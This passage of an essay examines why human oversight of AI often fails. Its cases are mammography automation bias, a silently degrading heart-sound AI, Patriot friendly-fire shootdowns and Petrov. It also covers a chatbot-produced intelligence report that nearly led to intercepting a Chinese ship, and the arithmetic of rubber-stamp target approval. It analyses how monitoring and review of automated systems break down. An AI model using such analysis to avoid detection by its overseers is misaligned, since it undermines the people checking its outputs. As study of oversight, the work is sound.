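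The evidence that AI outperforms specialists is stronger for a related task, identifying high-risk women whose mammograms look normal. In the Norwegian data, Transpara gave its top score to about 45% of the mammograms that preceded an interval cancer, all of which radiologists had cleared. It also gives that score to many women who stay healthy. An Australian team has built a score that identifies women with a clear mammogram whose risk is similar to that of women with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations, according to a 2026 summary by France's Institut National du Cancer. DenseBreast-info, an educational website, says that such tools detect patterns human readers cannot see, that they predict cancer slightly better than standard risk models, and that adding family history generally doesn't improve their predictions.

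A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but can't check a risk score this way if it depends on patterns people can't see. The supervisor can only test such scores by waiting and counting how many of the patients develop cancer, which shows how good the scores are on average but not whether any one of them is right.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how incorrect AI suggestions affect radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

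| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that this was surprising.

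These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than with real systems, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The figures also compare how radiologists did with right and wrong suggestions, so the gap includes the help they got from right ones. A rating one step off counts as an error even where it would make no difference to the patient, as between "normal" and "benign".

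In another experiment, the most experienced readers were unaffected by the AI's false marks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they could not see the mark and 23% when they could. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. With only three readers in each group, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the effect of experience varies with the task.

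Both experiments concern wrong AI suggestions that the reader can see. In screening, the AI's more dangerous error is failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

This matters for a scheme like MASAI's, because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has seen that the AI marked nothing. If two unaided readers each caught 71% of such cancers independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.29², or 92%. A single reader influenced by the AI would catch 39%. The 92% figure is too high, because real readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers. The study was also small and used an unusually large share of AI errors. MASAI's totals already include any such losses, and AI-supported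 screening still found more cancers overall. But the women whose cancers the AI misses may be worse off than under double reading, even if women as a whole are better off.

One way to avoid the problem is to hide the AI's result from radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's score. If the score was above a set level, the mammogram went to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This makes the AI a much better independent check, because it can add suspicious cases without influencing radiologists to dismiss their own. The study found this method better than conventional double reading, but two radiologists still have to read every mammogram.

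### A heart-sound AI that slowly failed

The mammography experiments mixed right and wrong suggestions at a steady rate. But a good system can also get worse while doctors are using it, for instance after a software fault or a change of equipment. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. Of the 48 participants described as physicians, 18 were final-year medical students.

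Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from a supposed AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the recordings in each set of ten were abnormal, so by the third set the system was no better than random guessing.

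Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half had to answer first and could then revise. Requiring people to answer first is a popular remedy for automation bias because it makes them think before the AI's answer can sway them.

With the AI's help, participants were right 81% of the time in the first block, less often than the AI alone. Their accuracy fell as the AI got worse, to 58% in the last block. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working without it. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 reported a decline.

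Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help participants. In the last block, those who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small and individual scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that deciding first makes people less accurate. It is better evidence that deciding first does not stop people from deferring to a failing AI, because this group's first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI failed, and participants often gave up correct ones.

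Schlicker and colleagues think the reason may be that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no worse than before. Someone who is told that a system is 96% accurate, and then keeps disagreeing with it, may reasonably conclude that the problem is their own hearing. In the last block, that reasoning led people to defer to a system that was always wrong, when they would have scored 100% by doing the opposite of what it suggested.

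The participants' job was much like screening medical images: they decided whether a heart sound recording was normal, with the AI's classification and a plot of the sound to help them. Radiologists might do better, since they specialise in the images they read, whereas only 11% of the participants specialised in cardiology and about a sixth had used digital recordings of heart sounds before. In other ways, the experiment was easier than real supervision, because the AI went from good to useless within 40 cases and, in the last block, the plot no longer matched the sound. A hospital's system might decline a little each month while the doctors using it are tired and short of time.

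### When the doctor makes the result worse

In the first block, doctors and students working with a 90% accurate AI did worse than the AI did alone. This fits the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which people working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

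In a trial that Sánchez describes, fifty doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model that is now long outdated. The median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It is unclear why access helped the doctors so little, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

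Adding a person to a better AI may make results worse, but in MASAI neither the AI nor the radiologists were clearly better at reading mammograms. This is one reason the trial went so well. Another may be how it divided the work. The AI determined how many radiologists should read a mammogram, and the radiologists decided whom to recall. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. These had a positive average result, but there were too few of them to be conclusive.

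Doctors might also learn when to trust an AI if they found out more often whether it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, the human and AI together did about 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but without it they did about 0.17 worse. When the AI also explained its answers, they did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. Explanations may have seemed useless on average because they help people who can find out which explanations go with right answers and mislead people who can't.

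The evidence is tentative because none of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, and those that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues also point out that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. This is a serious limitation in breast screening because a radiologist soon hears whether a recalled woman has cancer, but may hear of a missed cancer only after reading thousands more mammograms. Screening programmes could shorten the delay by having radiologists practise with the AI on old mammograms whose outcomes are known.

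### Do doctors lose their skill?

Bainbridge feared that operators would lose the skills they need when automation fails. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the video. In 44 randomised trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

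Zhou also reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked only at examinations done without AI at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In the three months before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 such examinations. In the three months after, when they used AI in some of their other examinations, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648. If the AI caused the drop, regular use had made the doctors worse at working without it.

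Critics offered several other explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. One doctor told The Hospitalist that in such a small dataset, their own detection rate might vary by chance by 8% or more.

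Chance is the weakest of these objections. One doctor's rate could easily fall six percentage points by chance, but a drop that large across 19 doctors would be unlikely. The increase in workload is harder to dismiss, because the researchers did not randomize when the AI was introduced. The practical harm is also uncertain, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

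A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

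| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. These doctors were still learning during the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill. That explanation works less well for the experienced group.

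Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. An earlier study found that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when AI is running, and a doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might keep waiting for a while when none appear. This habit would be less serious than a lost skill, but it would do the most harm in the hours after an AI system fails, when doctors have to examine patients without it.

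### Letting AI clear scans alone

If doctors often miss an AI's errors and sometimes add their own, a hospital might do better without their review. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues for designing some medical AI to work with little oversight from clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the argument. Such systems could bring expert care to places with few specialists and little money. Requiring a skilled doctor to check every output would keep AI out of these places, which need it most. Price wants developers to test systems under the conditions in which people will use them, with experts checking random samples afterwards.

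A program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, already works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. The program still misses about one case in eight, but a clinic without an eye specialist would otherwise miss more.

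Breast screening is a harder case because the alternative is two radiologists. Suppose a programme let Transpara clear every mammogram that scored 1 to 9. In the Norwegian data, the newer version gave these scores to 6.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. At that rate, the programme would miss 17 of the 262 cancers found in MASAI's double-reading group. But Transpara would also give its top score to about 41 of the 93 women who went on to have interval cancers. If radiologists, with far fewer mammograms to read, could find 17 of those 41 cancers, the programme would find as many as double reading did. It is unclear whether they could, because the Swiss radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31% of such mammograms, even with hindsight.

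The calculation also depends on the software version. With the older version, which MASAI used, 12.9% of the cancers found at screening scored 1 to 9, twice as many as with the newer one. This update improved the software, but one that made it worse would reach every clinic in the screening programme at about the same time. If AI clears mammograms alone, no second reader can catch what it misses, and the first sign of a faulty update may be women with lumps a year later.

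However, having a doctor in the loop does not reliably protect against that danger. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing those alerts all along, but as Sánchez points out, they see one patient at a time, so they cannot tell how a system performs across thousands.

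### What regulators allow, and what monitoring could catch

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The EU's AI Act also legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, Knowable Magazine reports. Doctors usually make the decisions with advice from the AI, but the retinopathy program is an exception.

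Rules for monitoring are a weaker safeguard. Manufacturers in the United States and the EU must report serious incidents involving their devices, but a missed cancer rarely looks like an incident, because every screening programme has some interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Price told Michigan Law that someone should monitor how well the person and the AI perform together over time. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to spot a malfunction, because they can follow results across many patients.

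Random checks of cleared mammograms, which Price recommends, would reveal little. In MASAI's AI group, about 1.5 women in 1,000 had an interval cancer. If just under a third of those cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, as in the Swiss study, about one in 2,000 cleared mammograms contains a visible cancer that was missed. An expert who rereads 1,000 of them would expect to find half a missed cancer if the AI is working normally and one if it is missing twice as many, a difference too small to detect.

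Counting the cancers found at screening is much faster. If a programme expects to find *N* cancers, chance alone typically moves the count by about √*N*. A fault that hides a fraction *f* of the cancers becomes fairly clear when the shortfall, *fN*, reaches twice that, which happens when

*N* = (2/*f*)².

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a day and normally finds 6.4 cancers among them, the rate in MASAI's AI group. If an AI update makes the programme miss a fifth of those cancers, the shortfall shows by the time it would normally have found 100, which takes about 16 days. This is far better than waiting for interval cancers to appear.

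The same method is too slow if the fault affects only a few women. Suppose the update causes half the cancers to be missed on one make of scanner, which is used for 5% of women. The programme's total falls by only 2.5%, and the shortfall takes 6,400 expected cancers, or 1,000 days of screening, to stand out. If the programme counts that scanner's results separately, 16 expected cancers are enough, which takes about 50 days. But someone has to think of separating results by scanner, and there are many other ways to divide up the women.

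A programme can also run each new version on old mammograms with known outcomes before using it on patients, much as the Norwegian researchers did when they compared versions of Transpara. This could catch a bad update, provided the old mammograms include enough from every make of scanner the programme uses. It would not catch a fault that appears only with scanners the programme buys later.

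## Air defence and military intelligence

Armed forces automated much of air defence decades ago, because a crew cannot track a ballistic missile and work out an interception by hand in the time available. More recently, they have begun using AI to sift intelligence and propose targets, tasks in which speed is useful but seldom essential. In both kinds of work, a person usually has to approve what the machine proposes, or can at least stop it. That person often sees only what the machine displays, and no one can reverse the damage if a missile hits the wrong target.

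### How Patriot works

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and normally works under a battalion headquarters. Its computers track objects in the sky, classify each one and display the results as icons on the crew's screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery can also send an aircraft a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

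Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot works much lower, in crowded skies. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because it handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use it. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, because the missiles left too little time for people to handle each step. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident in the automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and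 experience.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It counted eight successes and one probable success. Patriot was superhuman at this task, since no crew could have intercepted the missiles by hand. It was much less reliable at telling missiles from friendly aircraft. In two other engagements, Patriots destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

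### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the second one began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew of a nearby battery saw an icon showing such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their rules allowed them to shoot in self-defence. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

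The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Most of the causes it identifies existed long before the crew saw the icon.

| What went wrong | When someone could have put it right |
|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad | Before the war, by fitting them to the weapons Iraq was known to have |
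| The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit showed no warning | When engineers designed the warning, or by a check after take-off |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | Before the battery went on duty |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to headquarters | Before the battery went on duty |
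| The procedures for returning aircraft took no account of where the Patriots were | During planning |
| The crew fired when waiting would probably have led Patriot to reclassify the aircraft | During the final minute |

Only the last of these was up to the crew, and their training had made them more likely to get it wrong. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but had done little to learn how to spot false alarms. US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

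The crew also had almost nothing to check the classification against. A missing IFF reply may have seemed to confirm it, but Patriot's computer already used a missing reply as one of its criteria, so the crew were looking at the same evidence twice. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the battery's only source of identification was the encrypted Mode 4 signal, which left it with no alternative when that signal failed. The British inquiry thought the missing Mode 1 codes had made the accident more likely, but if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, Mode 1 would have failed too. A data link would have been a better safeguard, because headquarters could have told the battery about the aircraft without relying on the aircraft's own equipment.

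### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made Patriot report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible launch, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a new type of missile that uses its own seeker to steer into the target. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to an F/A-18 returning from a mission. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala. White had written in his last e-mail home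 that avoiding American Patriots was one of the top concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

The commanders had added the standby step so that Patriot could not fire without a human decision. A person did make that decision, but thought they were deciding something else. How well an override or any other human control works depends on how well the operator knows what the machine will do next.

Military investigators blamed operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A reprimand would also have done little to help the next director, who would still have had to remember each battery's mode.

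### Two friendly aircraft among eleven targets

Patriot's errors were extremely rare as a share of friendly sorties but common as a share of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and batteries engaged nine genuine missiles. Suppose that a system detects every missile and raises a false alarm on only one in 20,500 friendly sorties, so that it handles 99.995% of them correctly. Over the whole war it would raise nine true alarms and two false ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would hit a friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, or 18%.

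Those are the actual totals from 2003, although the F/A-18 did not set off the alarm. The true error rate per observation was lower still, since the Defense Science Board estimates that around 60 batteries had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of alarms are false, which depends on both how many enemies there are and how good the system is. A crew who had heard only that Patriot was very accurate could easily have assumed that almost every alarm was real.

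The figure was worse for anti-radiation missile alarms, the type the Tornado triggered. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles, and the only object that a battery shot down as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it.

### Would more human control have helped?

The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses. Mode 4 IFF had worked badly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews who had learned to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks better than a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

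Hawley agrees that the Army trusted Patriot naively but is less hopeful about operators. In 2004 an Army general asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers, as Bainbridge did, that people cannot do this kind of work reliably. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. One of the investigators later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

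Both are partly right. An operator with more authority but the same icon and the same lack of an IFF response would probably still have fired at the Tornado, while one with a data link and practice at recognising false alarms might not have. The British inquiry concluded that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew see that the aircraft was friendly. More control is therefore useful mainly when the operator also has information that the computer has not already used.

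The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught trainees how to question a classification. But it did not lengthen training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley reports that by 2017, mistakes like those of 2003 were still happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took a more drastic step and barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can obtain approval. The rule did no harm in 2003 because no more missiles came, but it might have led to many deaths if the enemy had still had missiles to fire.

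### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who was right to disbelieve a machine. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow when a satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". His instructions were to pass such a warning to the leadership. Instead, he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, then waited. After 23 minutes, with no explosions, he knew he had been right. Investigators later found that the system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches, and that the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

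Petrov gave several reasons for the decision, some to the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) and others in an account by the broadcaster RFE/RL. Radar operators had told him that they saw no missiles. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He was also suspicious because the alert had passed all 28 or 29 checks so easily. And it seemed odd to him that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles.

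The radar operators gave Petrov an independent check that the Patriot crew lacked, but it was weak at first because ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence that the alert was false. An attacker who hoped to survive would need hundreds of warheads to destroy the Soviet missiles before they could launch. Petrov could judge the alert against what an enemy would plausibly do, but the Patriot crew could not rule out their alarm that way, because an enemy might well fire a single anti-radiation missile at a radar.

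Petrov also had more to gain by waiting. Most of the Soviet arsenal would survive five missiles, so the leadership could still retaliate if the attack was real, whereas reporting a false one might start a war. If the Patriot crew had waited, the missile might have killed them. They had also heard that their system was reliable, while Petrov knew that his was new. A general disposition to doubt machines would not be an improvement, since pilots died at Überlingen because one crew disregarded a machine's good advice. Petrov's doubts were useful because they rested on particular facts about the alarm.

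The story is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50–50, and thought that colleagues with a purely military education would have reported it. A safeguard that depends on who is on shift is a poor one. It is also uncertain whether a report would have led to a nuclear strike. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on data from one system, without confirmation from radar and other sources. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought that the Soviet leadership was frightened enough to strike first.

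### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, September 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

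*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the incident as CNN's sources described it. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board by the time officials examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

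CNN based this account on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Two sources described the preparations for boarding. The statement that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is not publicly known what prompted the officials to look again.

The chatbot was faster than people and could combine a wider range of material, but it was not a superhuman analyst. Nothing in the account suggests that it was better at judging what the material meant. This makes the case different from Patriot's interceptions of ballistic missiles. An experienced analyst with enough time and the original documents might well have seen that the evidence was too thin.

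The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers who receive a report in the standard format reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, because producing such a report used to require it. AI can produce the same format without anyone weighing them. Rewriting the finding added no evidence, but made it look as if someone had checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, said in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI makes it easier for officers to be confident in a finding while making its source harder to see.

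The officials stopped the operation after checking the original intelligence. Rereading the report alone would probably not have revealed any errors. CNN found that the US military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. It would help if every report that might lead to the use of force identified which conclusions came from AI, and if someone who did not write the report compared those conclusions with the original intelligence.

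### Minab and Maven

On the first day of the same war, an American strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating, drawing on reports by Bloomberg and the *Washington Post*, writes that the strike probably resulted from outdated data. The school was one of about 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day in a barrage coordinated with the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps commanders choose and manage targets. Palantir has since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

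Maven's part in the strike is still unclear, and none of this establishes that AI chose the school. A person may have put the building on a target list years earlier, or software may have picked it out from an old record. The reports also do not show who reviewed the target or for how long. The later change to Maven is evidence that Palantir saw a weakness worth fixing, but does not prove that this weakness caused the strike.

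If outdated data was the cause, a better algorithm alone would not have prevented the error. A system can process an outdated record of a building flawlessly and still produce the wrong result. A reviewer who reads the same record will accept that result, for the same reason that the Patriot crew accepted what their screen showed. Palantir's change could help if it makes the system search for newer evidence or flag old records. If it only makes the system process the same records twice, the error will remain. A recent photograph or a report from someone who knows the town would be a better check.

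### How approval becomes a formality

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Each target can be reviewed for longer than that, because many people can work at once and planners can vet targets before a war begins. But the earlier a building is vetted, the more likely its use is to have changed by the time of the strike, so someone should check it again shortly before, when there is least time to do so.

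The problem is one of capacity. Suppose a careful check of one target takes *T* hours and the reviewers have *H* hours between them. They can check *H*/*T* targets, however many the system proposes. As in the arithmetic of review, the system errs with probability *e* and a careful check catches an error with probability *d*. If there are *N* targets, more than the reviewers can check, the expected number of errors that get through is

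*e*(*N* − *dH*/*T*).

Take a system that is wrong about 2% of targets, and reviewers who have 400 hours, need two hours a check and catch 80% of the errors they look for:

| Targets proposed | Share carefully checked | Wrong targets proposed | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 50% | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20 | 3.2 | 16.8 |

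When the system proposes five times as many targets, reviewers wrongly approve 21 times as many, although the system is no less accurate and the reviewers work just as hard. A person has still approved every target, so the process looks the same on paper. The reviewers could instead spend 24 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets, but this helps only if most errors are quick to find.

Something like this may have happened in Gaza. The Israeli magazine *+972* alleged that soldiers early in the war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Keating repeats this as an allegation. If it is accurate, the soldiers' approval did little or nothing to reduce the error rate.

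Reviewers are also under pressure to approve. Petrov said that if he had passed the alarm on, "nobody would have said a word against it." A reviewer who stops a strike has to justify the delay at once, while one who approves a bad target may never learn of the mistake. Automation bias adds to this pressure, which would exist without it.

Commanders could limit the number of targets to what their reviewers can properly check. The military objection is that a slower attack gives the enemy time to move its weapons and shoot back, which also kills people. This is a serious argument for striking mobile launchers quickly, but a much weaker one for buildings, which will still be there after another day of checking.

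### When there is no time to deliberate

A battery under missile attack cannot slow down. If 20 ballistic missiles arrive within two minutes, a crew that approves each interception has at most an average of six seconds for each. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that such an attack requires a high level of automation. Operators who supervise too closely would be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through.

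A large attack also makes automatic fire safer in one respect, because a smaller share of alarms are false. With 200 enemy missiles instead of nine, and the same two false alarms, friendly aircraft would be about 1% of the targets instead of 18%. The same system and settings could therefore suit a massive attack but not Iraq in 2003.

But lack of time does not justify every automatic launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had very little time. They needed others to have made better decisions earlier, when there was time to think. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile to match the weapons Iraq had. Planners could have created safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the Defense Science Board recommended. These choices specify when the system may fire, and people can debate and test them for months before a war.

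Patriot's design made this harder. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few chances for operators to influence an engagement. A better system would let commanders allow automatic fire against fast, high-altitude missiles while requiring approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This would probably have saved the Tornado only if the system treated ambiguous tracks as possible aircraft, and it would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. The crew would still need to know which kinds of target the system could engage by itself.

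### What the United States and China have agreed

In 2024 the American and Chinese governments stated jointly that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The statement does not restrict the use of AI in early-warning systems, in intelligence analysis or in the advice leaders receive before deciding, and it does not cover conventional weapons. Neither the Soviet false alarm of 1983 nor the report about the Chinese ship would have violated it.

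The understanding of November 2026 is broader but less definite. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) notes that China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. Without an agreed text, neither government is committed to a particular rule for any weapon, or to letting the other check what it does.

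Even a written commitment to human involvement might change little. American air-defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the term. In practice, officials could accept "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough. People were involved in both Patriot shootdowns, and an analyst asked the chatbot about the ship. A rule that might have prevented these errors would have to specify what evidence a person must see before approving the use of force, and what the system may do when there is no time to show it to them.

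## Mathematical proofs too long to read

A mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true without following its proof if a simple, trustworthy program has checked every step. Radiologists and air-defence crews have no comparable check. An extreme test of this method came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the general approach, and Anthropic's model Claude did much of the rest.

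The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take almost 600 days to finish, and would be going too fast to notice a subtle error. Yet the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof a day after its release, in the Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

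### How Lean checks a proof

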